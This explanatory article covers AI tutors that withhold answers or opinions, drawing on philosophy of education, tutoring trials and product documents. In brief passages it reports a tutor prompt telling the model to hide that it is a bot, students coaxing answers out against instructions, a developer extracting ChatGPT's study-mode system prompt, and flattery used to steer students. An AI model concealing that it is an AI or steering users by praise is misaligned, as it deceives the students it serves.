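# AI tutors that leave the reasoning and the conclusion to the learner

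## What it means for a tutor not to tell

An AI tutor is a computer program that teaches one learner at a time through conversation. Most current ones run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Chatbots normally answer the questions they are asked, but some developers build tutors that ask, hint and check, or lay out several views of a disputed matter, and leave the reasoning, the conclusion, or both to the learner. The broad term for such a program is a non-directive tutor. Developers hope that students will learn more by doing the work themselves, and that they will make up their own minds on moral and political questions.

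What it means for a tutor to hold back depends heavily on the question. Suppose a student asks for x in the equation 3x + 5 = 17. An ordinary chatbot replies that x is 4, probably with the working. A non-directive tutor asks what the student could do to both sides to leave 3x on its own. The student writes 3x = 22. The tutor asks what happened to the 5 on each side, and the student sees that they added 5 on the right when they should have subtracted it, corrects the line to 3x = 12, and divides by 3. The tutor never stated the answer, but the exchange could end only at x = 4. If the student had stopped at x = 5, the tutor would have kept asking questions.

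Now the same student asks whether voting should be compulsory, as it is in Australia. The tutor explains that supporters think near-full turnout makes governments answer to people who would otherwise stay at home. Opponents think the right to vote includes a right not to, and they doubt that reluctant voters choose with care. The tutor asks which argument the student finds stronger and how someone on the other side would reply. When the student asks for the right answer, the tutor isn't holding back a known one like x = 4. The exchange can go well whether the student supports compulsory voting, opposes it or stays undecided.

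A settled question has a known answer, as the equation does. A contested question is one on which reasonable, informed people still disagree, such as whether voting should be compulsory. A single topic can include both kinds. Whether Australia fines people who fail to vote is settled (it does), and a tutor that avoided answering would be unhelpful.

| | Tutor tells | Tutor withholds |
|---|---|---|
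| **Settled question** (solve 3x + 5 = 17) | Gives x = 4, with or without the working | Asks and hints until the student reaches x = 4 |
| **Contested question** (should voting be compulsory?) | Gives a verdict and argues for it | Gives the main positions and the reasons for them, and no verdict |

The right-hand column covers two separate habits. Answer-withholding means making the learner work towards an answer the tutor already has. Declining to push a view means having no conclusion that the learner is supposed to reach. A tutor can do either without the other. The equation tutor withholds the answer, but its purpose is to get the student to believe that x is 4. A tutor that writes a long essay giving the best arguments on each side of compulsory voting leaves the student little to work out, but it doesn't push a view. Michael Hand, a philosopher of education, calls teaching directive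 when the teacher intends to persuade students that a claim is true or false. The equation tutor is directive by that test, even though it counts as non-directive in the broad sense.

A tutor that only asks questions can still push a student toward an opinion if it chooses the questions badly. Suppose a tutor discussing voting asks whether it is fair that richer people turn out more, whether a government should be able to ignore those who stay at home, and whether a small fine would be such a burden. The tutor asserts nothing, but a student who goes along with it will arrive at compulsory voting. This is steering, which means leading a learner to a predetermined conclusion through chosen questions and prompts. Steering is what a tutor should do when teaching a student to solve an equation, but on a contested question it is persuasion, and it is harder to spot than an open argument because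 there is no stated claim to disagree with.

Researchers have studied the top row of the table far more than the bottom one. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) describes a growing line of work on tutors for maths problems, and points out that this work relies on a checkable correct answer, which rules out subjects where understanding is open-ended. Maths problems are easier to study because a script can check whether a student got the right answer.

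### From Socrates to study mode

The best-known precedent for the equation tutor is the geometry lesson in Plato's *Meno* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1924). Socrates questions an enslaved boy and tells Meno, "I am not teaching the boy anything, but merely asking him each time." He asks how long the sides of a square must be for its area to be double that of a square with two-foot sides. The boy says four feet, but when Socrates draws that square, the boy finds that its area is sixteen square feet, not eight. He tries three feet, gets nine, and admits that he does not know. Socrates regards this as progress because the boy now has a reason to search. More questions and drawings lead the boy to the answer, the diagonal of the original square.

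Many of Socrates' questions in Plato's *Meno* need only a yes, and he decides what to draw. Marshall (2019), in *Socrates' defensible devices in Plato's Meno*, describes the standing complaint that leading questions hand over a ready-made argument bit by bit, so the learner merely agrees and loses the chance to think. Marshall still defends Socrates, because a novice may have no argument to offer yet and can start from a borrowed one. Socrates also leaves Meno to defend his new opinions to Anytus, his angry host, who is sure to object. This defence depends on what happens after the questioning. A tutoring program that ends the session once the learner has said yes to each step gives them no one to defend their new opinions to.

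The approach in the table's bottom row has a more recent precedent in the Humanities Curriculum Project, which the Nuffield Foundation and the Schools Council, a British curriculum body, commissioned Lawrence Stenhouse to develop in 1967 for pupils aged 14 to 16. *Changing the World of the Classroom by Understanding It* (Rudduck, 1988) gives a colleague's account of the project. Pupils discussed matters such as war, divorce and the roles of men and women, using collections of evidence that ranged from literature to journalism. The teacher acted as a "neutral chairperson", who questioned pupils and set standards for reasoning but stayed out of the argument, because a teacher's authority might lend one opinion undue weight. Stenhouse accepted that a course can fix its outcomes in advance when the aim is to master a skill, but he objected to doing so when the aim is understanding, because it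 limits genuine inquiry. His distinction is close to the one between the table's two rows.

Critics on the left saw bourgeois indoctrination in the teacher's neutrality, while critics on the right saw revolution, and the Schools Council suppressed the project's materials on race. According to Bagley, in *Teaching About Race Relations*, an evaluation of those materials found that lessons by specially trained teachers using the neutral-chairman method produced moderate shifts towards tolerant attitudes. The shifts are welcome, but they show that students' opinions can move in a particular direction even when the chairman gives no opinion. It is hard to say whether the cause was the choice of evidence, the discussion, or simply the hours spent on the subject.

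Tutoring software developed separately, and almost entirely around settled questions. From the 1980s researchers built programs that followed a student through an algebra or programming problem and offered hints for each step. People had written the hints beforehand, so the designers knew exactly what the software could reveal. A stuck student could ask for increasingly specific hints, the last of which often gave the step away. In 2007 Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who worked on such programs, used the term "assistance dilemma" for the difficulty of giving students enough help to keep them from stalling, but not so much that they skip the effort that produces the learning.

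Language models removed that limit. In March 2023 Khan Academy, a non-profit that publishes free online lessons, introduced Khanmigo, a tutor whose hints were composed on the spot by a model. *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (Axios, 2025) reports that Khanmigo had 700,000 users across 380 American school districts by the 2024–25 school year. The article also covers the study mode that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in July 2025, which asks questions and gives hints. Anthropic and Google released similar modes the same year. A student can switch off ChatGPT's study mode in the middle of a conversation and then ask for the answer.

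### How a language model becomes a tutor

A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of writing to predict what text comes next. It produces a reply by adding one small piece of text at a time. A developer can turn a general model into a tutor by putting instructions, called the system prompt, before the conversation. Students normally don't see these instructions.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a report on a trial in British classrooms, reproduces the prompt template used by the maths platform Eedi. Before each request to the model, Eedi filled in the template with the student's current activity, the misconception it had diagnosed and a predicted score. The template includes the line "Do not give the student the answer" and an instruction not to let students know that the model is a bot.

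A system prompt telling a tutor not to give away the answer doesn't guarantee that it won't. Google's LearnLM Team (2024) explains in *LearnLM* that system instructions are meant to take precedence over anything a user types later. But the model processes the instruction and the student's messages as a single body of text, so repeated requests for the answer can still affect its reply. Answer leakage occurs when the tutor reveals the answer or the key idea before the student has worked for it. Schools and companies told the LearnLM Team that they wanted to be confident an instruction such as "do not give away the answer" would hold even when a student tried to get round it.

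The instruction also has to overcome a habit. After the initial training on text, companies train their models further to be helpful assistants, and the LearnLM Team describes the result as systems "tuned to present information by default". Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, measured how strong the habit is. They took 14,637 replies that 203 students had received from a chatbot during an American university course on AI. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and its system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant" and nothing more. A second use of the same model then sorted the replies by how much of the work each one did for the student:

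| What the reply does | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Solves the task completely | 55.2% |
| Explains an approach that the student must still apply | 40.3% |
| Hints at a relevant concept or the place of an error | 0.3% |
| Prompts the student to reason or try | 2.0% |
| Gives no real help with the task | 2.2% |

The more than fourteen thousand replies included only forty-three hints. Requests for finished code don't fully explain this, because questions about concepts drew nearly as much direct help as requests to write something. The sorting of replies agreed with human judges only about three times in four, but most of its mistakes confused explanations with full solutions, and it more often undercounted the solutions. A larger limitation is that these figures describe one course and one model, which is now old. They also don't show that so much help was bad for the students, which would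 take a different kind of study to determine.

Developers who want more than a system prompt can train the habit into the model. The LearnLM Team began with example conversations, each opening with an instruction that described the tutor's teaching style, so that the model would learn to follow teaching instructions in general rather than one fixed style. The team then asked people to rate how well replies followed the instruction, trained a second model to predict those ratings, and used its scores to adjust the tutor. This step worked considerably better than the examples alone. The resulting pedagogy-tuned model still needs a system prompt, because the team concluded that good tutoring varies too much between ages, subjects and cultures to build in a single definition.

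### How to read a trial

Experiments are needed to find out whether not telling helps students. Comparing students who choose to use a tutor with those who don't is a poor test, since keen students tend to opt in. A randomised trial assigns the tutor by chance, so the students who get it and those who don't, called the control group, are alike on average in everything else. If students with a question-asking tutor do better than a control group with no help, the tutor works, but perhaps any help would have worked too. To test whether withholding matters, the control group needs a similar tutor that tells students the reasoning and the conclusion.

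Trials report their effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure the typical spread of scores in a group. If the control group averages 60 marks on a test with an SD of 15, and the tutored group averages 63, the effect is 3 ÷ 15, or 0.20 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.20 SD lifts a student from the 50th percentile of the control group to about the 58th, ahead of 58 in every 100 untutored students. The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government, calls this eight-point gain the improvement index. The index applies only to an average student, because the same 0.20 SD moves a student at the 10th percentile to about the 14th.

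By the usual convention, which the Clearinghouse's *Procedures Handbook, Version 4.0* follows, an effect is statistically significant if a useless tutor would produce a difference at least that large less than one time in 20. Significance doesn't measure whether the effect is big enough to matter. An old rule of thumb from the psychologist Jacob Cohen counts 0.2 SD as small and 0.8 SD as large. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, thinks this is badly misleading for schools. Across 747 randomised trials, the median effect on standardised tests was 0.10 SD, so Kraft proposes calling effects of 0.20 SD or more large and those under 0.05 SD small. Measured effects tend to be larger in small studies and on narrow tests closely matched to the lessons. The most famous figure in tutoring, Benjamin Bloom's 1984 gain of 2 SD, came from three or four weeks of lessons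 on probability or map-making. Later trials of daily tutoring over a whole school year found effects 8 to 20 times smaller on standardised maths tests.

Results also vary with the tutor and the learners. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies in which one AI tutor seemed to help struggling middle schoolers a little and another lowered college students' grades.

Many students who are offered a tutor hardly use it, so a trial can report both the effect of offering the tutor and the effect of using it. Suppose a school offers a tutor to 1,000 students, 400 of them use it, and the 1,000 as a whole finish 0.08 SD ahead of the control group. The effect of the offer is 0.08 SD. If the other 600 gained nothing and nobody in the control group used the tutor, the effect of use is 0.08 ÷ 0.4, or 0.20 SD. Comparing the 400 directly with the control group would be misleading,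 because students who choose to use the tutor may be keener than the rest. A head teacher deciding whether to buy the program for everyone should look at the 0.08, unless the school can get the other 600 to use it.

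## When a teacher may aim at a belief: the philosophical arguments

Whether a tutor should try to change a student's beliefs at all depends on what teachers owe their students. Trials can't settle that, though they can show whether students learn more from a tutor that holds back. Philosophers of education have argued over the question for decades, almost always with human teachers in mind, and much of the recent argument starts from Michael Hand's definition of directive teaching.

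That definition depends on whether the teacher intends to persuade, not on how they teach. *Moral education in the community of inquiry* (Hand, 2020) distinguishes directive teaching from didactic teaching, which is teaching by telling. A maths teacher who guides pupils to an answer without stating it is directive but not didactic. A lecture on the arguments for and against eating meat could be didactic without being directive. A non-directive teacher still has some influence. *When to teach for belief* (Tillson, 2017) describes teaching that promotes an interest in politics and an understanding of its ideologies, but no allegiance or opposition to any of them.

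Hand's rule for when to be directive, the epistemic criterion, depends on what people know. If they know that a claim is true, and its truth is the subject of the lesson, the teacher should teach it as true. If they know that it is false, the teacher should correct any students who believe it. If a claim is unsettled but plausible enough to deserve serious thought, the teacher should present it as possibly true and not try to persuade students either way.

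Hand applies the rule to morality as well as to science. There are decisive reasons to keep promises and not to cheat, so teachers should aim to convince pupils of both. The arguments about eating meat and about a duty to vote are inconclusive, so teachers should only make sure that pupils understand them. Hand puts the prohibition on homosexual acts among the standards that teachers should persuade pupils to reject. Many people disagree, but Hand doesn't think disagreement is enough to make a question open. Aldridge's *Reading Task*, a guide to an earlier paper of Hand's, explains that if disagreement were enough, teachers would have to stay neutral on whether the earth is flat. Hand's paper examined three arguments that homosexual acts are wrong and found none of them rationally defensible.

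### Hand's two arguments

Hand argues for each half of the rule separately. Teachers should promote what the evidence settles, because students who see a teacher stay neutral on a well-supported claim may conclude that agreement, not evidence, justifies a belief. Teachers shouldn't promote what the evidence leaves open, because the evidence alone won't persuade students. The teacher would have to add something else, such as emotional pressure, and producing beliefs that way is indoctrination.

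Tillson thinks both arguments fail. Against the argument for promoting settled claims, he sides with two other philosophers of education, Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith. When a teacher sets a maths problem and withholds the answer, students correctly infer that she wants them to find it, not that there is no answer or that reasons don't matter. Hand could reply that this teacher is still directive, since she will send the class back to try again if their answer is incorrect. Tillson accepts that, and thinks something would be wrong if she never checked. But he sees no harm in a teacher sometimes posing a question with a known answer and never planning to reveal it, and Hand's argument depends on this being harmful.

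Tillson objects to the argument about indoctrination by pointing out that evidence can make a belief reasonable without making the opposite belief unreasonable. Hand himself says that reasonable people disagree about religion. If a believer came to her faith through a sensible reading of the evidence, she could take a student through the same reading, and the student could come to believe without being tricked.

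Hand has more recently argued that teachers can't *reliably* pass on a contentious belief by appealing to reason alone, and this version stands up better to the objection. One student might reasonably be won over by the believer's case. But if thirty students hear a fair account of evidence that points both ways, some will probably end up on each side, so a teacher who wants them all to agree will need more than the evidence.

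Hand's argument has an exception that could cause trouble for AI tutors. Hand holds that teaching an unsettled claim as true isn't indoctrination if students see the teacher as an intellectual authority on the matter, because it can be rational to believe an authority. Hand assumes that all but the youngest pupils know their teachers have no special authority on religious truth. But a student used to getting correct answers about chemistry and French from a chatbot may also see it as an authority on God or taxation.

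### Beliefs that matter too much to leave open

Tillson keeps a narrower version of the epistemic criterion and gives a different reason for it. He calls a proposition momentous when being wrong, undecided, or ignorant about it would make a serious difference to someone's life. His example is that smoking greatly increases the risk of cancer. If only doctors knew this, and a heavy smoker with lung cancer asked his doctor why nobody had told him, "You never asked" would be a terrible reply. People who know something this important have a duty to volunteer it, and a teacher who lets students go on believing the opposite does them a moral wrong, which is worse than teaching badly.

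Teachers should also avoid presenting unsettled claims as true, because doing so gives students more confidence than the evidence supports and shuts out alternatives that may be correct. Tillson argues that it would be absurd to teach that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs with the same certainty as that dinosaurs existed. He thinks teachers should look to the consensus of experts to decide what is settled, since they mostly pass on knowledge that they didn't produce. Darwin may have known that natural selection was true while other biologists were still arguing about it, but it became reasonable to teach it as knowledge only once they had accepted it.

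Expert consensus is much easier to find on smoking than on morality. In *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry*, Sowey and Lockrobin (2020) point out that people who share a moral standard may still disagree about what justifies it, what its terms mean and how it applies to a particular case. They accept that a teacher can pass on a moral belief without indoctrinating anyone, but they worry that teachers will mistake their own side of a controversy for the settled view, because people reason more generously about what they already believe. Hand replies in *Directing moral inquiry* (2020) that it is reasonable to ask teachers to tell justified standards from controversial ones. That may be true for a teacher with one class and a term to prepare. The developers of a tutor that will discuss anything with anyone have a harder job, and if they misjudge a question, every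 student who asks it gets the same mistake.

Tillson's argument is a good reason for tutors not to answer every question with another question. He thinks that even asking a class whether vaccines cause autism can do damage, because it suggests that informed people are still in doubt. He would raise the question only if students already believed the claim or were likely to pick it up. In a chat with an AI tutor, the student usually chooses the topic. If a worried student asks about vaccines and autism, "What do you think, and why?" is a poor response, and an even-handed list of arguments is worse. The tutor should say that vaccines don't cause autism, and could then help the student see how researchers found out.

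### Rival rules

Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, who study political discussion in American schools, think a different test is sometimes better for political questions. Under their politically authentic criterion, roughly, a question is open if it is being contested in actual politics, for instance on a ballot, in court or between parties. This is far easier to check than whether both sides are reasonable, and it prepares students for the arguments they will meet as voters. But a party can make a question count as open by disputing something the evidence has settled. If a party denied that smoking causes cancer, its denial wouldn't be a reason for teachers to present the matter as open. The criterion therefore works best for questions about what a government should do, once teachers have separated out the facts.

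Hand has argued against another political test, under which a moral question is open if the basic rights and liberties that a state upholds don't favour either answer. The test is a sensible limit on what the state may force people to do, but teaching isn't force. Governments shouldn't force people to eat vegetables, but schools reasonably encourage children to eat them.

Warnick and Smith object to any rule that ties a teacher's approach so tightly to the state of the evidence. Students need to learn several things about being rational, including confidence in their own reasoning and humility about it, and each may need a different approach. They propose soft-directive teaching, in which the teacher says which position she finds most reasonable, gives her reasons, and asks students to think hard about why she might be wrong. They also worry that encouraging a belief, beyond presenting the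 evidence for it, is a non-rational push. If the evidence is convincing, students don't need the encouragement, and if they believe because the teacher told them to, the evidence isn't what convinced them.

Tillson replies that believing what one is told is often rational. Someone who reads in a good encyclopaedia that Everest is higher than K2 doesn't need to measure them. Strong evidence also doesn't always convince people, since many reject evolution or think that vaccines cause autism. His main complaint is that a soft-directive teacher uses the same tone for everything. If she says "this is what I find most reasonable, but I might be wrong" about both the existence of dinosaurs and the cause of their extinction, students can't tell which claim is more certain. Language models can easily develop the same fault, because a developer can put a phrase like that into a system prompt and get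 it in every reply.

Gregory (2014), in *The Procedurally Directive Approach to Teaching Controversial Issues*, argues that teachers should direct how students inquire but leave the conclusion to them. A procedurally directive teacher insists that students give reasons, look for evidence and answer objections. Gregory's main example is same-sex marriage, where legal and political theorists disagree even about how to frame the debate. Some think the state should promote good ways of living, some think it should not judge which ways are good, and others treat marriage as a matter of civil rights. Other philosophers had used the first two frameworks to justify teaching a particular conclusion. Gregory turns all three into questions for students and has them discuss which framework they should use.

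Tillson thinks this expects too much of schoolteachers, who can't be experts on how to weigh evidence in every field, and of students, who know even less. If a class discussion casts doubt on special relativity, the class probably hasn't understood it. A language model partly makes up for the limits of the teacher's knowledge, since it has a working knowledge of more fields than any teacher, but it doesn't remove the difficulty with students. A fifteen-year-old can follow excellent procedures and still reach a false conclusion about relativity, and a tutor designed never to direct conclusions would have to leave the error uncorrected. Gregory's approach suits contested questions well, where there is no such error to correct, and it gives a tutor plenty to do besides listing the arguments on each side.

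### When leading questions are fair

Gregory thinks steering, like the other methods of directive teaching, makes it hard to persuade students rationally and may even defeat the purpose. Hand thinks good teachers often steer. The geometry lesson in Plato's *Meno* is a good test of both views because the reader can see who contributes each idea.

In Benjamin Jowett's translation of Plato, Socrates invites Meno to watch for any point where Socrates tells or explains something to the boy instead of drawing out his opinion. The boy's first two guesses are his own, and both are wrong. Socrates then adds three squares to the original to make one large square, and points to a line that runs from corner to corner of each small one. The boy has never mentioned such a line. When Socrates asks how big the space inside the four lines is, the boy doesn't understand, so Socrates takes him through it. Each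 line cuts a small square in half. The tilted square inside the lines contains four halves and the original contains two, so the tilted square is twice the size. Socrates asks Meno whether the answers all came out of the boy's own head, and Meno says they did.

The boy's answers may have been his own, but Socrates introduced the diagonal, which is the solution. If a tutoring program did the same, its developers would call it answer leakage. Socrates is also directive by Hand's definition, as is any tutor with a fixed answer.

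The lesson is still fair to the boy, because he can check the diagonal for himself by counting halves. If he had counted five, he would have seen his mistake in the drawing. He never has to take Socrates' word for anything important. Socrates also tells Meno that the boy's new opinions are still like a dream, and that the boy will need the same questions many times and in different forms before he knows the matter as well as anyone. A tutoring program could follow this advice by asking the student to double a new square, with sides of three feet, without a drawing.

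The leading questions about compulsory voting, such as whether a small fine would really be such a burden, are different. If a student says that it would, no drawing or sum could show that they're wrong. If they say that it wouldn't, they may have thought about it, or they may just have noticed which answer the tutor seemed to want. They also can't see the questions that the tutor left out, such as whether people have a right not to vote. A tutor who asks leading questions respects a student's judgment when the student can check each step without relying on the tutor, but is covertly pushing a conclusion when the order and wording of the questions persuade the student in place of evidence. Experiments can test whether questions shift people's beliefs in this way, and a later section describes some.

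Even fair steering may involve some pretence. Hand's recent papers concern the community of inquiry, a method of teaching philosophy in which pupils build on and challenge one another's ideas while the teacher mostly facilitates. Some of its supporters say an inquiry isn't genuine unless the teacher joins in as an equal who is also trying to find out. Hand finds this unrealistic because a teacher's first duty is to her pupils' learning, so she always has an agenda they don't share. Following the philosopher Laurance Splitter, Hand adds that a question needn't actually be open for pupils to inquire into it, so long as it feels open to them. *The role of directive moral teaching* (2020), which draws on experience of writing an ethics curriculum for primary schools in New South Wales, supports Hand and recommends even more direction.

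Sowey and Lockrobin agree that discussions of settled questions can be satisfying, but warn that students may lose trust if the inquiry is never really open. Students who discover that the teacher already had the answer may start looking for clues to what she wants. An AI tutor could avoid much of this by telling students at the start whether a question has a known answer. This would do little harm in a maths lesson, where everyone expects an answer anyway. On a moral question, it would reduce the feeling of openness that Splitter values, but students would know whether they were looking for an answer or making up their minds.

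### Stating a view and teaching for it

Hess and McAvoy say that teachers disclose when they tell students their own views and withhold when they don't. Disclosure differs from directive teaching because a teacher can share an opinion without trying to get students to adopt it. Tillson compares three sentences a Christian teacher might use. "Jesus is the son of God" is a claim about the world, and it puts some pressure on students to accept it. "We believe that Jesus is the son of God" goes further by telling students what they themselves believe. "I believe that Jesus is the son of God" is mainly a report about the teacher, and students can more easily accept or reject the belief.

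A teacher can also push a view that she never discloses. Tillson uses the term "micro-directivity" for the small signals that do this, such as a nod, a "that's right", a sceptical eyebrow, or a habit of challenging one student's comment and letting another's pass. Chatbots often open a reply with praise, which can have the same effect. If a tutor writes "Great point!" when a student defends compulsory voting and "Have you considered the other side?" when a student attacks it, it is taking sides, even if it declines to give an opinion when asked.

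There seem to be good reasons for an AI tutor to keep to the arguments on contested questions, even though disclosing a view needn't be directive. A human teacher's opinion reaches a class or two, and those students will have other teachers with other opinions, but a popular tutor might give the same opinion to hundreds of thousands of students. It is also unclear what "I believe" would mean coming from a chatbot, so the phrase may not soften a claim as it does for a teacher.

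Hand's definition of directive teaching depends on the teacher's intention, which makes the epistemic criterion of little practical use. Tillson imagines two teachers who do exactly the same things in class, one meaning to persuade and the other not. Only the first is directive by Hand's definition. The definition also excuses a careless teacher who pushes a view without meaning to. Tillson would consider conduct as well as intention. A teacher who marks an answer correct, nods at it or asserts it acts like someone who wants students to believe it, and teachers shouldn't act that way towards claims that people can reasonably reject. He admits that it may be impossible to list such actions in advance, because so much depends on the situation.

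The problem is worse for a machine. A language model may have no intentions in the relevant sense, and if it has any, nobody can simply ask the model about them and trust the reply. Hand also defines non-directive teaching as teaching with the intention of not persuading. Tillson notices that this leaves out a teacher who intends neither to persuade nor to avoid persuading, and a chatbot might be such a teacher. The developers do have intentions, and some of them are written in the system prompt, but a model can favour one side of a question even when its developers did not intend it to.

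It makes more sense to judge the tutor by what it does and the developers by the care they take. Tillson holds that people do wrong when they negligently risk harm, not only when they intend it. A company that released a tutor to schools without checking its answers on contested questions could be at fault in this way, even if it had taken care to write a neutral prompt. Some definitions of neutrality don't mention intention. Jonathan Stray's, covered in a later section, depends on whether people on opposing sides approve of an answer.

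### The Beutelsbach consensus

German teachers of politics have worked for decades with a short set of principles that deals mostly with conduct. In 1976, after years of conflict between rival schools of thought, specialists in political education met in Beutelsbach, a town in southern Germany. They never voted on a text. Wehling (1977), in *Konsens à la Beutelsbach?*, set down afterwards what he took them to have agreed on:

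1. Teachers may not overwhelm students, by any means, with the opinions they would like them to have, and so keep them from judging for themselves.
2. Whatever is controversial among scholars and in politics must also be controversial in the classroom.
3. Students should learn to analyse a political situation and their own interests in it, and to look for ways to influence it.

The ban on overwhelming students covers any means, so it applies to loaded questions as much as to lectures. The rule on controversy is close to the epistemic criterion where scholars disagree, and to Hess and McAvoy's criterion where politicians do. The rule helps less when scholars agree and politicians don't, as on some questions about climate change. Wehling described the result as a minimal consensus, and it leaves hard cases like these to teachers.

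The principle about students' interests adds something missing from most of the philosophical debate. A tutor that follows it would go further once the student understood both sides of compulsory voting. It might ask how the law would affect the student's own family, and what someone who wanted to change the law could do.

None of the principles requires teachers to hide their opinions. The commentary on the second treats a teacher's own standpoint as fairly unimportant as long as opposing views get a hearing, and suggests that teachers may need to add viewpoints that are foreign to their students' backgrounds. People have still read the text as requiring teachers to keep their opinions to themselves. *Beutelsbacher Konsens*, a guide on the education website of the state of Hesse, recounts how the right-wing party Alternative for Germany set up an online portal in Hamburg for reporting teachers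 who weren't neutral. The party claimed that the consensus required teachers to be neutral. In the public argument that followed, Germany's education ministers and human rights organisations set out what the consensus means and how schools should use it.

### The child's right to an open future

Wehling's principles protect students' judgment but give little reason for doing so. One possible reason comes from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who argued in a 1980 essay that children have a right to an open future. Millum (2014), in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, quotes the essay at length and criticizes its argument in detail.

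Feinberg argues that some rights, such as the right to choose a religion, can be used only by adults but can be violated while the person is still a child. A two-month-old infant can't walk down a public pavement, for example, but someone who cut off her legs would violate her right to do so later. Adults must therefore hold such rights in trust until the child is old enough to decide for herself. Applied to teaching, this would mean that a tutor shouldn't settle a child's religion or politics while she is too young to choose them.

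Millum replies that the example is misleading. Cutting off an infant's legs is an assault on her now, whatever it does to her future. It also takes away the capacity to walk, whereas most arguments about upbringing concern particular options rather than capacities. Adults have a right to own property, but that doesn't mean anyone has to give them any. Similarly, a child's right to develop the capacity for choice doesn't mean she must have any particular range of options.

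Millum also finds a more formal argument in Feinberg's essay. The argument is that adults have a right to make certain choices for themselves, that children will one day be adults with the same right, and that nobody may therefore make those choices for them now. Millum thinks the last step fails, because respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide at the time. If Amitabh lends Bailu a pen today, she may take it, even if he refused yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow. A small child isn't yet autonomous, so there is no present decision to respect.

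The argument depends on how open the future has to be. Feinberg sometimes writes that education should leave a child with as many opportunities as possible. That can't be right as it stands, since a child who spends every afternoon on the violin has less time to become a gymnast. Elsewhere Feinberg asks only that adults keep certain key options open, but Millum finds no method in the essay for deciding which options are key. In a later article, *No right to an open future*, Millum concludes that the justified claims people make in the name of this right rest on children's interests or on other, less controversial rights. In *Featured Philosop-her*, Ebels-Duggan raises a difficulty about religious upbringing. Feinberg thought that Amish children lacked an open future because they had access to too few ways of life. But Amish parents also want their children to live by values the children accept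 for themselves, so anyone who objects to this upbringing has to explain what is wrong with it beyond the lack of other options.

For tutors, the open-future argument supports less than it first seems to. A chatbot that persuades a twelve-year-old to support a political party hasn't taken away her vote, and she may change her mind before she is old enough to use it. The more serious risk is that she gets used to being given her opinions. Millum's weakest version of the right to an open future, which he expects few philosophers to dispute, counts against that even though it protects only the child's development into someone capable of choosing. It doesn't count against directive teaching of settled matters, since people need knowledge and skills to choose well.

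### A Socratic assistant for moral questions

Before chatbots were common, *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, by the philosophers Lara and Deckers (2019), proposed an AI system that would help adults reason about morality without reasoning for them. The paper compares this system with two other designs. In "exhaustive enhancement", the machine decides what is right and people obey. Lara and Deckers reject this partly because people disagree about which moral theory to build in, and partly because obeying gives people no practice at moral thinking, so they may lose the ability. In "auxiliary enhancement", users tell the machine their values and it works out what those values imply. Other philosophers had suggested, for example, an adviser set up by Catholic experts for people who want to be good Catholics. Lara and Deckers think this still leaves users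 too passive, because the machine does the deliberating and never challenges their values.

Lara and Deckers's own design, Socratic enhancement, has no built-in moral theory and no stored list of the user's values. The user proposes an answer to a moral problem, the assistant examines it, and the user makes the final judgment. The assistant would check factual claims against evidence, point out unclear concepts, look for logical errors, and compare the user's judgment with ethical debate and common opinion. It would also warn users when hunger, tiredness or noise might be affecting their judgment, and advise them on how to carry out their decisions. Lara and Deckers imagined sensors and a voice assistant connected to large databases. A language model can now do most of the conversational part with a system prompt. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) gives the same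 priority to users' ability to decide for themselves, and argues that AI could improve on human moral instruction only if it served that aim.

The sample questions show how hard it is to examine people's views without leading them. "What makes you think that?" leaves the reasoning and the conclusion to the user. "Are you aware that your assertion has no scientific basis?" is effectively a statement, although a fair one if the assertion has no such basis. "Do you know that this is not a common value?" is harder to defend. On a contested question, the user learns from it that they are in the minority, which puts pressure on them without giving them a reason to change their mind.

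The design also favours one view about moral reasoning. The assistant would press users to bring their judgments under a single ultimate criterion, rather than appeal to everyone's happiness in one case and to respect for persons in another. Some moral philosophers think there are several basic values and no master rule for ranking them, and a user who agreed with them would keep hearing that their position was incoherent. Lara and Deckers themselves say that someone who rejects the value of consistency makes no logical error, as part of their argument that computers can't make moral judgments. They expect the demand for consistency to appeal only to users who already care about it, but an assistant that is meant to have no ethical perspective would first need to find out whether a user does.

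Lara and Deckers spend longer on the objection that better judgments may not lead to better behaviour, because people with strong emotions or weak wills don't always do what they think is right. They answer that good arguments can change what people care about. They expect the assistant to be more persuasive than a human partner, because people will trust it to be free of human limitations. They also suggest that virtual reality could make the effects of users' choices on distant strangers more vivid.

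This answer is hard to reconcile with the promise to leave the decision to the user. If the assistant has no view about what is right, it seems to have nothing to persuade people of. If it does have a view, it is steering them, which the design was supposed to avoid on contested questions. Lara and Deckers also suggest that users will trust the assistant more if its personality resembles their own and its language suits their emotional state. But a familiar manner also makes bad arguments more persuasive, so a user who trusted the assistant for that reason would be less able to tell when its reasoning was wrong.

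## What product documents and official rules ask of tutors

Several companies now offer tutors that question students much as the assistant imagined by Lara and Deckers would. The companies' announcements, help pages and system prompts record what the designers want these tutors to do, and governments have begun to publish requirements too. Such documents are good evidence of intent, on which Hand's definition of directive teaching depends, but weaker evidence of behaviour, because a language model doesn't always follow its instructions.

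### Three study modes

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025 as a system prompt, which it had written with teachers, scientists and experts in teaching, according to *Introducing study mode* (2025). It chose a prompt over further training so that it could change the mode quickly as students responded, and it accepted that the mode would make mistakes and behave inconsistently in the meantime. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

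Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, got the instructions by asking ChatGPT for them. Models sometimes invent text when asked for their prompts, but Willison (2025), in *OpenAI*, reports that several different requests produced the same text, which makes invention unlikely. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the text and may have changed it since.

In the copy of the prompt that Willison posted as simonw (2025), ChatGPT has to find out the student's level, build on what they already know, and guide them with questions, hints and small steps. It must ask only one question at a time and must not solve a maths or logic problem in its first reply. In a practice quiz, the student gets two tries before ChatGPT reveals the answer. The prompt sets no such limit for homework, so the model has to judge how long to withhold the answer when a student is stuck. The prompt is also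 written as if there were always an answer for the student to find, and it doesn't cover questions such as whether voting should be compulsory.

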